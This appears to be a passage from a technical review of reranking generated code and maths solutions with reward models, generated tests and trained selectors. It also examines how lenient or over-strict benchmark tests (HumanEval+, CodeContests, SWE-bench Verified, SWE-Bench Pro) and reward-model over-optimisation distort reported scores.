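| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Generated tests | 55.9% | 60.4% | 48.5% |

Tests written by the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 beat every reward model on both sets. Tests written by other models did not always do so, and on MBPP-R+ the two large reward models beat all of them. Tests written by the smallest model were far behind on both sets. Generated tests therefore rerank well only if a capable model writes them.

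Adding tests improved accuracy most for the strongest test-generating model. With DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on HE-R+ rose from 78.4 per cent with five tests to 91.6 with 25. On MBPP-R+ it rose from 69.1 to 81.2 with 20 tests, then stopped improving. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct gained only about 4 points on HE-R+ between five and 25 tests. With 164 problems, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so small changes between successive test counts mean little.

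Models wrote worse tests when the prompt included a candidate program. Even with instructions that the program might be wrong, they tended to write tests that agreed with it. A model that writes tests should therefore see only the problem statement.

The evenly spread pass rates probably make generated tests look more effective than they are. If the generated tests are correct and resemble the benchmark's own, ten of them would have a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of catching a program that fails a quarter of the benchmark's tests, but only an 18 per cent chance of catching one that fails 2 per cent. Even 25 tests would catch the second program only 40 per cent of the time. Real candidate pools can contain many such near misses. The reward models may also have had an advantage, because the best program was often the reference solution and the others came from GPT-4o, so differences in style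 could have identified it.

### Reward models for other qualities of code

Most reward-model benchmarks for code consist of right and wrong Python solutions to well-known exercises. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) introduces a broader benchmark, Themis-CodeRewardBench, with about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages (C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby). Each pair tests correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security.

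Some of the pairs come from existing datasets. The rest come from GitHub, where developers record each change to their code as a commit. The researchers selected commits that the project had accepted and that changed one file for one clear purpose, such as closing a security hole. Several language models had to agree on the purpose, and a model then wrote an instruction that could have led to the code. The version after the change counts as the better one.

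The researchers tested more than 40 existing models alongside their own family, Themis-RM. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
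| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 61.3% | 66.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 79.9% | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 55.3% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 57.9% | 40.5% | 46.4% | 49.6% |

Existing models did much better on correctness than on the other criteria. AceCodeRM-32B, one of the better rerankers in the NVIDIA study, scored close to chance on readability and security. Even on correctness, most models were less accurate on code from real commits than on contest code. Few could distinguish a correct program from one that passes most but not all of its tests. This distinction matters most in reranking, but the benchmark has only 37 such pairs.

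Themis-RM had an advantage because its training data included commits that the same procedure collected from other projects and earlier years. The researchers' experiments suggest that training data matters. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter version only on pairs about correctness, it scored 90.3 per cent on correctness but 58.8 per cent on speed. A reward model trained only to predict test results will not necessarily give a higher score to the faster of two correct programs.

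Paul and colleagues also reranked pools of 40 programs per contest problem in C++, Java and Python, and measured how well each reward model placed fully correct programs among its top ten. Themis-RM-32B scored about 98 in all three languages. CodeScaler-8B, a much smaller model specialized for contest code, scored between 94.7 and 96.4. Athene-RM-70B, the best existing model on the pairs overall, scored between 24.9 and 29.3. These scores are not best-of-40 accuracies, because placing a correct program in the top ten is easier than placing one first.

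Nearly all of these models judge finished programs. Ahmadi and colleagues listed the open-weight code reward models available in September 2026 and found four families suitable for function-writing tasks. AceCodeRM, CodeScaler and Themis-RM are outcome reward models. Only CodePRM scores individual steps, and its developers had not declared a licence. The shortage of step-level models matters little for best-of-n reranking, which needs only a score for the finished program. It is a bigger problem for methods that use a reward model to steer the generator while it is still writing.

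### Why trained selection gained less on code

Another approach, generative selection, gives a reasoning model the problem and a numbered list of all the candidate solutions. The model reasons about them and returns the number of its choice. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for this task, rewarding it whenever it chose a correct solution. Each training list had 2 to 16 candidates, of which at least one but no more than half were correct, so that guessing would often fail.

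The researchers trained one version on mathematics and another on code. In the test below, each chose from eight solutions written by the original Qwen3-1.7B.

| Selector | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (pass@1) | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 38.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on mathematics | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on code | 44.6% | 36.8% |
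| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Perfect choice (pass@8) | 60.0% | 45.6% |

The model trained on mathematics closed 74 per cent of the headroom on the AIME, while the one trained on code closed only 28 per cent on LiveCodeBench. The AIME result is less impressive because a majority vote scored 52.6 per cent, which differs from the model's score by about half a problem on a 30-problem exam. No such vote is available for code, so even a modest selector can be useful there.

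Toshniwal and colleagues give two reasons for the smaller gain. First, tests are a less reliable training signal than comparing mathematical answers, since a faulty program can pass a short test suite and a correct one can fail because of formatting or a runtime problem. Second, judging a program means considering many things at once, including rare inputs and running time.

The second explanation fits the results for the larger model. Without any special training, Qwen3-8B closed 64 per cent of the headroom on the same LiveCodeBench programs, so a capable enough model could often tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Training the small model on code also gave it almost no advantage over training it on mathematics, even on code, and the difference of 0.4 points is within the variation between runs.

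### Reranking repairs to whole projects

A patch is harder to judge from its text than a short function, because its effect depends on the rest of the project. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested selection on SWE-bench Verified with three patches per problem, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose among them.

The three generators resolved 76.1 per cent of the problems on average. At least one of their patches was correct for 84.4 per cent, the highest score a selector could reach. The selector chose a correct patch for 78.2 per cent, which closed a quarter of the gap between the average and that maximum. Always using the patch from Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three generators, would have resolved 76.8 per cent. The selector's gain over that is seven problems in 500, which could be chance.

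The choice of measure can greatly change how good such a result looks. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses "selection efficiency", the accuracy of the selected patches divided by the ceiling. For the experiment with three generators, this would be 78.2/84.4, or 93 per cent, but a random choice would score 90 per cent because most of the patches were correct to begin with.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* also reports a clearer gain from a better selector. With the same generator, replacing the original verifier with one trained by reinforcement learning raised the share of problems resolved from 31.9 to 36.5 per cent. The new verifier rejected 87.4 per cent of wrong repairs, compared with 73.0 per cent for a version trained only to imitate examples, and accepted more of the right ones.

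Generated tests can rerank patches too, provided that they accept correct repairs that differ from the official one. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures this with 82,579 patches for 619 problems in ten programming languages. About a third of the patches are correct, so a test that rejected everything would be right about two thirds of the time. The benchmark therefore measures separately how many correct patches a test accepts and how many wrong ones it rejects. Its labels come from the official tests, however, so a generated test would lose credit for catching a fault that the official tests miss.

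## What goes wrong when the tests for code are incomplete or too strict?

A test suite can misjudge a program in two ways. A false pass is a wrong program that the tests accept, usually because none of them covers the case where it fails. A false fail is a right program that the tests reject, often because a test requires something the problem statement never mentioned. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a non-empty list, and one candidate is this Python function:

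```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

A function meant to return the largest number in a list passes three reasonable tests, returning 3 for [3, 1, 2], 5 for [5] and 7 for [0, 7, 7]. But it is wrong, because it returns 0 for [−4, −2] instead of −2. If those three tests are the only ones, the function is counted as correct, which is a false pass.

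Now suppose the suite also has a test that passes in an empty list and expects an error with the exact message "no numbers given". The one-line solution `return max(numbers)` is right for every list the task allows, but on an empty list it raises Python's own error, which is worded differently. The suite therefore rejects a correct solution, which is a false fail.

### How wrong verdicts change a reranking score

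Let a be a reranker's true accuracy, the share of problems on which it picks a program that really is correct. Let α be the share of its wrong picks that the tests accept, and β the share of its right picks that they reject. Its measured accuracy m is then:

$$m = a(1-\beta) + (1-a)\,\alpha$$

If α and β are the same for two rerankers, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (1 − α − β). With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, a true lead of 5 points is measured as 4.25, but the better reranker normally stays ahead.

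The rates can differ, however, even when both rerankers choose from the same candidates and are scored with the same tests, because they depend on which programs each reranker picks. In the following invented example, no correct program fails the tests (β = 0).

| Reranker | True accuracy (a) | False-pass rate (α) | Right picks | Wrong picks that pass | Measured accuracy (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
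| A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.600 | 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008 | 0.608 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.550 | 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.0675 | 0.6175 |

Reranker B scores higher although it is right less often. If A's figures stay fixed, B scores higher than A once B's false-pass rate exceeds about 13 per cent. This could happen if B's wrong picks fail only on rare inputs, while A's wrong picks fail more obviously. A selector that relies on generated tests may be especially likely to have a high false-pass rate, because it favours programs that pass typical tests, which are the only kind a weak benchmark has.

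A wrong verdict matters less when every candidate for a problem gets the same verdict. If the tests reject the whole pool, all rerankers lose the same point. Comparisons between rerankers become less reliable when the tests accept some of the wrong candidates or reject some of the right ones, because the scores then depend partly on differences between candidates that have nothing to do with correctness.

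Benchmark audits often report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is different from α. For reranker B this share is 0.0675/0.6175, or 11 per cent, while α is 15 per cent. The two can differ far more when correct programs are rare. Suppose a million samples include 100 correct programs, and the tests accept one wrong program in 5,000. About 200 wrong programs pass, so two thirds of the accepted programs are wrong even though α is 0.02 per cent.

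### How more tests changed HumanEval

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a method for adding tests to existing benchmarks. The resulting HumanEval+ has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, up from 9.6 in HumanEval. The same method was later used to build MBPP+.

EvalPlus works in four steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing inputs, and writes about 30 new inputs meant to be difficult.
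2. A program makes many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
3. Hand-written conditions, which the researchers added to 83 of the 164 problems, filter out inputs that the task doesn't allow.
4. A computer runs the candidate and the reference solution on each input, and the candidate fails if their outputs differ.

One of the programs this exposed was meant to return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's version sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a Python set, which does not preserve order. The elements happened to come out in the right order for the original test inputs, but not when [6, 8, 1] was compared with itself.

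Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and almost all scores fell. The table shows four of the models, each of which wrote one solution per problem using greedy decoding.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 |

ChatGPT was level with WizardCoder and ahead of Phind on the original tests, but behind both on the new ones. WizardCoder's new lead is only two problems, too few to mean much. Phind leads by six and, more importantly, the number of problems it solved fell by less than half as much as ChatGPT's. The original tests had overstated some models' performance more than others', as in the invented case above.

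Which tests were used mattered more than how many there were. The researchers cut the enlarged suite to about 16 tests per problem, keeping those needed to catch artificial bugs and incorrect programs written by other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0 per cent on this small suite, close to its 76.2 per cent on the full one.

EvalPlus takes the reference solution's output as correct, but 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions were flawed. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled special cases such as empty lists, and three were too slow. One that checked dates rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them.

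### Contest problems, where more tests brought new errors

Contest websites often keep their full tests private, so dataset makers collect the visible ones or write their own. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured how this affects scores. For each dataset, they took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and inspected one accepted solution to each.

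| Dataset | Accepted solutions that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, before extra tests | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, as released | 4% | 46% |

These are shares of accepted solutions, not values of α. They are high partly because the model had up to a million attempts per problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass. The share was lower when GPT-4 wrote one solution per HumanEval problem, with 20 of the 145 solutions that passed the original tests (14 per cent) failing EvalPlus's. The released version's 4 per cent is based on only two solutions out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to about 14 per cent.

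Li and colleagues got from 62 to 4 per cent by altering existing inputs at random and keeping a new input if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also dropped validation and test problems that still had too few tests. The average number of tests per problem rose from 12 to 204. Many slow programs still passed, so a reward model would have gained little credit for avoiding them.

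Random alterations can also produce inputs that break a problem's rules. For example, a problem may ask for an order in which to do tasks when some must come before others. If an altered input requires task 1 to come before task 2 and task 2 to come before task 1, there is no right answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *CodeContests+* that only 67.1 per cent of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests were valid.

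They then ran 1.72 million human submissions, already labelled right or wrong, on the tests for 10,166 problems. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the right submissions, both because some inputs were invalid and because many problems have several right answers but the dataset accepted only the one it had stored. Almost all of the dataset's problems are for training and only 165 are in its test set, so this finding applies more to the data used to train models than to published CodeContests scores.

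Wang, Liu and colleagues used two agents to replace the tests. One writes a program that generates inputs, including large and awkward ones, and the other writes a program that checks each input against the problem's rules. If an input breaks a rule, the first agent receives the error and revises its program. A third agent writes a custom checker for problems with several right answers. The new version used 25 tests per problem instead of about 100. It still had over 80 per cent more problems on which the tests accepted at least 90 per cent of right submissions and rejected at least 90 per cent of wrong ones.

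Later projects try to find tests that expose particular mistakes. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an agent that writes inputs designed to break contest solutions, and tries it on 2,000 problems from CodeContests+. *CodeContests-O* (2026) revises its tests using feedback from running solutions. Its tests accept 89.4 per cent of right solutions and reject 90.9 per cent of wrong ones, whereas the original CodeContests tests reject 81.5 per cent of wrong ones. Simply adding more tests to CodeContests+ caught nearly as many wrong solutions but rejected more right ones.

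In the formula, these rates make α about 0.09 and β about 0.11. If they held for a reranker's picks, a reranker that was always right would score only 89 per cent, and a true lead of 5 points would appear as 4. Even a carefully revised set of contest tests can therefore hide small improvements.

*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of problems from leading programming competitions, combines generated tests with expert curation. Its tests correctly judge every right and wrong solution in the makers' collection. That is a high standard, but the makers could keep adding tests until they met it. The tests might still miss a new model's mistake if no solution in the collection contains it.

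### Lenient tests in SWE-bench Verified

The tests in SWE-bench come from the developers who fixed each bug. The developers wrote these tests to confirm their own fix, not to separate every correct patch from every incorrect one, so the tests can be too strict about details of that fix and too lenient about everything else.

The strictness of SWE-bench's tests led OpenAI to create SWE-bench Verified. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task. In 61.1 per cent of tasks, at least one reviewer judged that the tests could unfairly reject correct solutions. One task's tests required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks for overly strict tests and other faults, and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified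 from the rest.

The screening form had a rating for tests that reject correct solutions, but developers could report tests that accept wrong ones only in a free-text comment. Unsurprisingly, outside researchers later found many wrong solutions that had passed the tests.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write more tests and reviewed any disagreement with the official fix by hand. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The official test removed values from both x and y, so a patch that crashed when only x had a gap still passed. The researchers also fixed the program that reads the test results, which sometimes read a log message as a test name. Together, the new tests and the repair exposed 169 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that had counted as correct, and changed the rank of 24.4 per cent of leaderboard entries.

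SWE-bench runs only the test files that the official fix changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on passing patches from three agents, and 7.8 per cent of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish passing patches from the official fixes, and found different behaviour in 29.6 per cent of patches. A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, so they inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11 per cent of passing patches were wrong overall, which inflated the agents' scores by about 6 points.

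The highest estimate comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*. They had GPT-5 write tests for code that the fix affects but the official tests never run. GPT-5 then wrote plausible wrong patches that passed the official tests, and more tests to catch any that its first tests missed. In one task, a program had to convert a database password to text before using it. The official test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

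The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, or 19.8 per cent. The UTBoost tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. The number of wrong patches found depends on how thorough the audit is, so a low count is weak evidence that a benchmark's tests are good.

The leaderboard's top two agents swapped places under the stronger tests, which is a real example of the reversal worked out above. The last column gives the formula's result with β = 0, assuming that the new verdicts are right.

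| Agent | Official tests | Stronger tests | False-pass rate of the official tests (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 44% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 35% |

TRAE fell from first place to fifth, and live-SWE-agent rose to first. TRAE had led live-SWE-agent by 7 tasks and then trailed it by 16, so neither order is certain. These systems write patches as well as choosing among them, but a reranker's score is calculated the same way.

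Some of the stronger tests were too strict. The researchers checked them by hand, found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the official fix, and corrected them. Without the new tests for those 53 tasks, the stronger tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15 per cent, so the main finding does not depend on the corrections.

### OpenAI's two audits of 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

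| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check features the description never mentioned | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 59.4% |

A task from the Python code checker pylint has tests that are too strict. The description asks for diagrams of a program to show its type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value each variable holds. The official fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the description doesn't mention. A patch that does the same work in a function with another name therefore fails before any check of the diagrams runs.

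A task from the mathematics library SymPy has wide tests, which cover all three reported problems that the official fix solved, although the task description includes only one.

The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and tasks with unfair tests are more likely than others to be in that group. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the full 500, but it did not cover the other 362. It was also unlikely to find lenient tests, because models tend to pass the tasks that have them. Its results are therefore compatible with the outside studies that found about 11 or 20 per cent of passing patches wrong. SWE-bench Verified has both unfair tests, which lower scores, and lenient tests, which raise them.

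OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly for this reason and partly because models had memorised some of the fixes. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that experts wrote a list of requirements for every task and checked that its tests were relevant and gave consistent results. These steps should have prevented faults like the one in the pylint task.

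They did not prevent enough of them. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after an audit of the 731 public tasks, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways:

- AI agents examined each flagged task several times, with access to the project's code and the ability to run tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the 731.
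- Five experienced engineers judged each flagged task from its description, tests and official fix before they saw the automated analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 per cent.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30 per cent lies between the two. The faults were tests that were too strict or checked too little, and descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements. In one task, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description called for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so a program that followed the instructions would fail.

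Unlike the February audit, this one screened every public task. But the reviewers looked only at the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed. Models must also have passed some of the broken tasks, because the best model had scored 80.3 per cent. If every broken task had been impossible, the highest possible score would have been about 73 per cent by the agents' count, or 66 per cent by the engineers'. Models may have passed these tasks because the tests checked too little, or because they guessed a hidden requirement or knew the original fix.

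### How lenient is SWE-Bench Pro?

The two OpenAI reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The agents named this as the main fault in 4.1 per cent of all tasks and the engineers did so in 9.4 per cent. Outside studies suggest that even the higher figure is too low.

Yu, Cao and colleagues applied their method to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed. The stronger tests lowered agents' scores by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro was much harder for the agents, so difficult tasks can evidently have weak tests too. Using only tasks that some agent had passed makes the drop larger than it would be across the whole benchmark, but a drop this large is still hard to reconcile with a fault that affects only one task in 25.

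The start-up Datacurve looked for both kinds of error, VentureBeat reported in May 2026. It picked 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the patches worked. The official tests accepted a wrong patch in 8.5 per cent of cases and rejected a right one in 24 per cent. These figures appear to be shares of all the patches reviewed rather than values of α and β, because they add up to roughly the overall error rate of 32 per cent that VentureBeat gives. If so, the official tests understated the models' true success rate on these tasks by about 15 percentage points.

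The corresponding figures for Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, were 0.3 and 1.1 per cent. Datacurve has a commercial interest in that comparison, 30 tasks is a small sample, and the judge could be wrong. But the company's finding that false fails outnumber false passes agrees with OpenAI's reviews, in which over-strict tests and missing requirements were prominent problems.

A strict test such as the one for `get_annotation` makes a reranker's result largely a matter of luck. Suppose a pool has five patches that all fix the fault, but only one uses the expected name. The pool appears to have 80 points of headroom, but a reward model has no fair way to identify the passing patch, because nothing in the description favours it. A low score on such a task doesn't measure how well the reward model recognises correct code.

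### Repairs and their limits

The cheapest repair is to generate tests and check them against a reference solution. UTBoost's tests cost $1.60 per task, and SWE-ABS's cost about $5 for each task that they made stricter. With both methods, any oddity in the reference solution can become a requirement, as in the 53 tasks that Yu, Cao and colleagues had to correct. If a reranker also uses generated tests, and the same language model writes those and the grading tests, both sets may miss the same cases, and the reranker's score will then be too high.

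OpenAI now calls for benchmark tasks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, instead of tasks taken from a project's history. The developers can make the description and the tests match from the start. But writing tasks this way is slow and expensive, which tends to keep benchmarks small. DeepSWE, for example, has 113 tasks, so a score of 50 per cent has a standard error of almost 5 points, which is larger than many differences between rerankers.

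AI agents make it practical to audit hundreds of existing tasks. But in OpenAI's July audit, the agents' fault categories overlapped with the engineers' in only 74 per cent of cases, and the agents reported fewer lenient tests than the engineers did. Agents therefore seem more useful for finding suspect tasks than for certifying that the rest are sound.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on a cleaned subset of tasks. Reranking studies can add a second score with little extra computation, because the candidates already exist and only the tests have to run again. A researcher who compares two rerankers on HumanEval can grade the same picks on HumanEval+, and one who uses SWE-bench Verified can run the published SWE-ABS tests. If the rerankers change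 order, the first result depended on which wrong programs the original tests accepted. If the order stays the same, the result is better supported, though a cleaned subset has fewer tasks and therefore a larger sampling error.

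## Does reranking keep improving as more candidates are drawn?

Drawing more candidates makes the pool more likely to contain a correct solution, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model scores above every correct one. Accuracy rises while the first effect is stronger and falls when the second is stronger.

Suppose each candidate has a 10 per cent chance of being correct and a 0.1 per cent chance of being an overrated wrong solution, which outscores every correct one. All other wrong solutions score below the correct ones. Best-of-n then succeeds if the pool has at least one correct solution and no overrated one. The probability of this is 0.999ⁿ − 0.899ⁿ, where the first term is the chance of drawing no overrated solution and the second is the chance of drawing neither an overrated nor a correct one.

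| n | Pass@n | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 64.5% |
| 44 | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 90.5% |
| 400 | 100.0% | 67.0% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 36.8% |

This reward model ranks a right solution above a wrong one in 99.9 per cent of comparisons, yet reranking accuracy peaks at 44 candidates and then falls. The earlier example with six candidates showed the same rise and fall on a smaller scale.

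### The 2021 study of grade-school problems

Reranking mathematics solutions with a trained reward model goes back to the OpenAI study that introduced GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 6 and 175 billion parameters on the GSM8K training problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from each model, and a program labelled every solution correct or incorrect based on its final answer. They trained a second model, called a verifier, to predict this label after every token.

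The generator went through the training problems only twice. Further passes kept improving its single best guess, but they made its samples too alike, and the chance that at least one of 100 samples was right fell sharply.

Reranking improved accuracy over fine-tuning alone by about as much as making the model 30 times larger. It did not help when the training set was small, probably because the reward model memorised correct answers instead of learning to recognise correct reasoning.

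With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that drawing more candidates eventually produces wrong solutions that the reward model scores highly. They used 100 candidates for most tests, which gave most of the improvement with much less computation.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is a fall in true quality under stronger selection. Measuring it requires many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A proxy then chose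 the best of n answers, and the gold model scored the choice.

They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the generator's own distribution. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

$$KL = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, this gives 0 for one candidate, 1.40 for 10, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3. If d is the square root of this divergence, the average gold score, measured from the generator's unselected answers, follows the curve

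$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak is at 100 candidates, the formula gives 86 per cent of the maximum gain at 10 candidates, 92 per cent at 1,000 and 74 per cent at 10,000. The gain disappears only at about 5 million. Because the curve is quite flat around its peak, a benchmark that tests only a few nearby values of n could easily miss the decline.

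Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it also predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data led to higher gold scores. However, the answers responded to general instructions, and the gold scores came from a model, so the constants may differ for mathematics or code.

The decline must come from something beyond ordinary random error, such as rare but very large errors or a systematic bias toward some kind of bad answer. If a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing a higher proxy score would always raise the expected gold score. If that noise varied as much as the gold score itself, the expected gold score would rise by half as much as the proxy score.

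Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to the analysis. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and K is the strength of selection, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Once K exceeds log M, drawing more candidates brings no further gain unless the training data also grows, and it may cause over-optimisation. Increasing the training data from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit on the gain by only 41 per cent. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies with an R² of 97 to 99 per cent.

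### Thousands of samples in 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used far larger pools, drawing 10,000 solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. Pass@n rose from 82.9 per cent at 100 samples to 98.44 per cent at 10,000. They tried selecting answers by majority voting, by best-of-n with the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, and by a vote weighted by that model's scores. All three methods had levelled off by about 100 samples, and the largest improvement between 100 and 10,000 was from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent, or about one problem.

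Some of the correct answers in such large pools could be lucky guesses, reached without valid reasoning that a reward model could detect. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct answers and found valid reasoning in over 90 per cent, so the reward model had valid reasoning to detect in most of them. They did not check MATH solutions, where guesses may account for part of the rise in pass@n.

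Pass@n also kept rising on code. For Gemma-2B on CodeContests, it rose from 0.02 per cent with one sample to 7.1 per cent with 10,000. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, it rose from 15.9 per cent with one sample to 56 per cent with 250.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of voting, whether plain or weighted by reward model scores, approaches a fixed limit as the number of samples grows. Once each answer's share of the vote has settled, more samples no longer change the winner. The weighted vote has a higher limit than the plain vote if the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average.

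### The limit set by imperfect tests

A system can also keep sampling programs until one passes a set of tests. If the tests accept some wrong programs, the system's accuracy on a problem cannot exceed the share of passing programs that are correct, no matter how many programs it samples.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit by selecting programs with HumanEval's original tests and grading them with the much larger HumanEval+ suite. Using the original tests for both steps would have hidden false passes, which are programs that pass the original tests but fail the larger suite. The researchers drew at least 200 programs per problem from each generator. Weaker generators produced more false passes, and many could not match a single sample from GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The same pattern appeared on MBPP+.

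They also calculated the best number of attempts when a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four generators compared, and when the penalty was high enough, it was better to make no attempts.

The best limit on attempts is low because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that on half of the problems, each attempt has an 80 per cent chance of being correct and a 1 per cent chance of being a false pass. On the other half, the chances are 1 and 2 per cent respectively. If each false pass loses 4 points, the average score per problem is 0.35 for one attempt, 0.38 for up to two and 0.36 for up to three. With up to 100, it falls to −0.64. Two attempts are enough to solve most of the easy problems,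 and further attempts mostly add false passes on the hard ones.

The best number of attempts varied between model families. False passes increased quickly for Llama-3.1-70B but much more slowly for the Code Llama models, so the Code Llama models could use many more attempts when a wrong program did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference. They used tests written by people. Tests written by a model might also reject correct programs, which would change the calculation.

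### Which wrong solutions win in large pools

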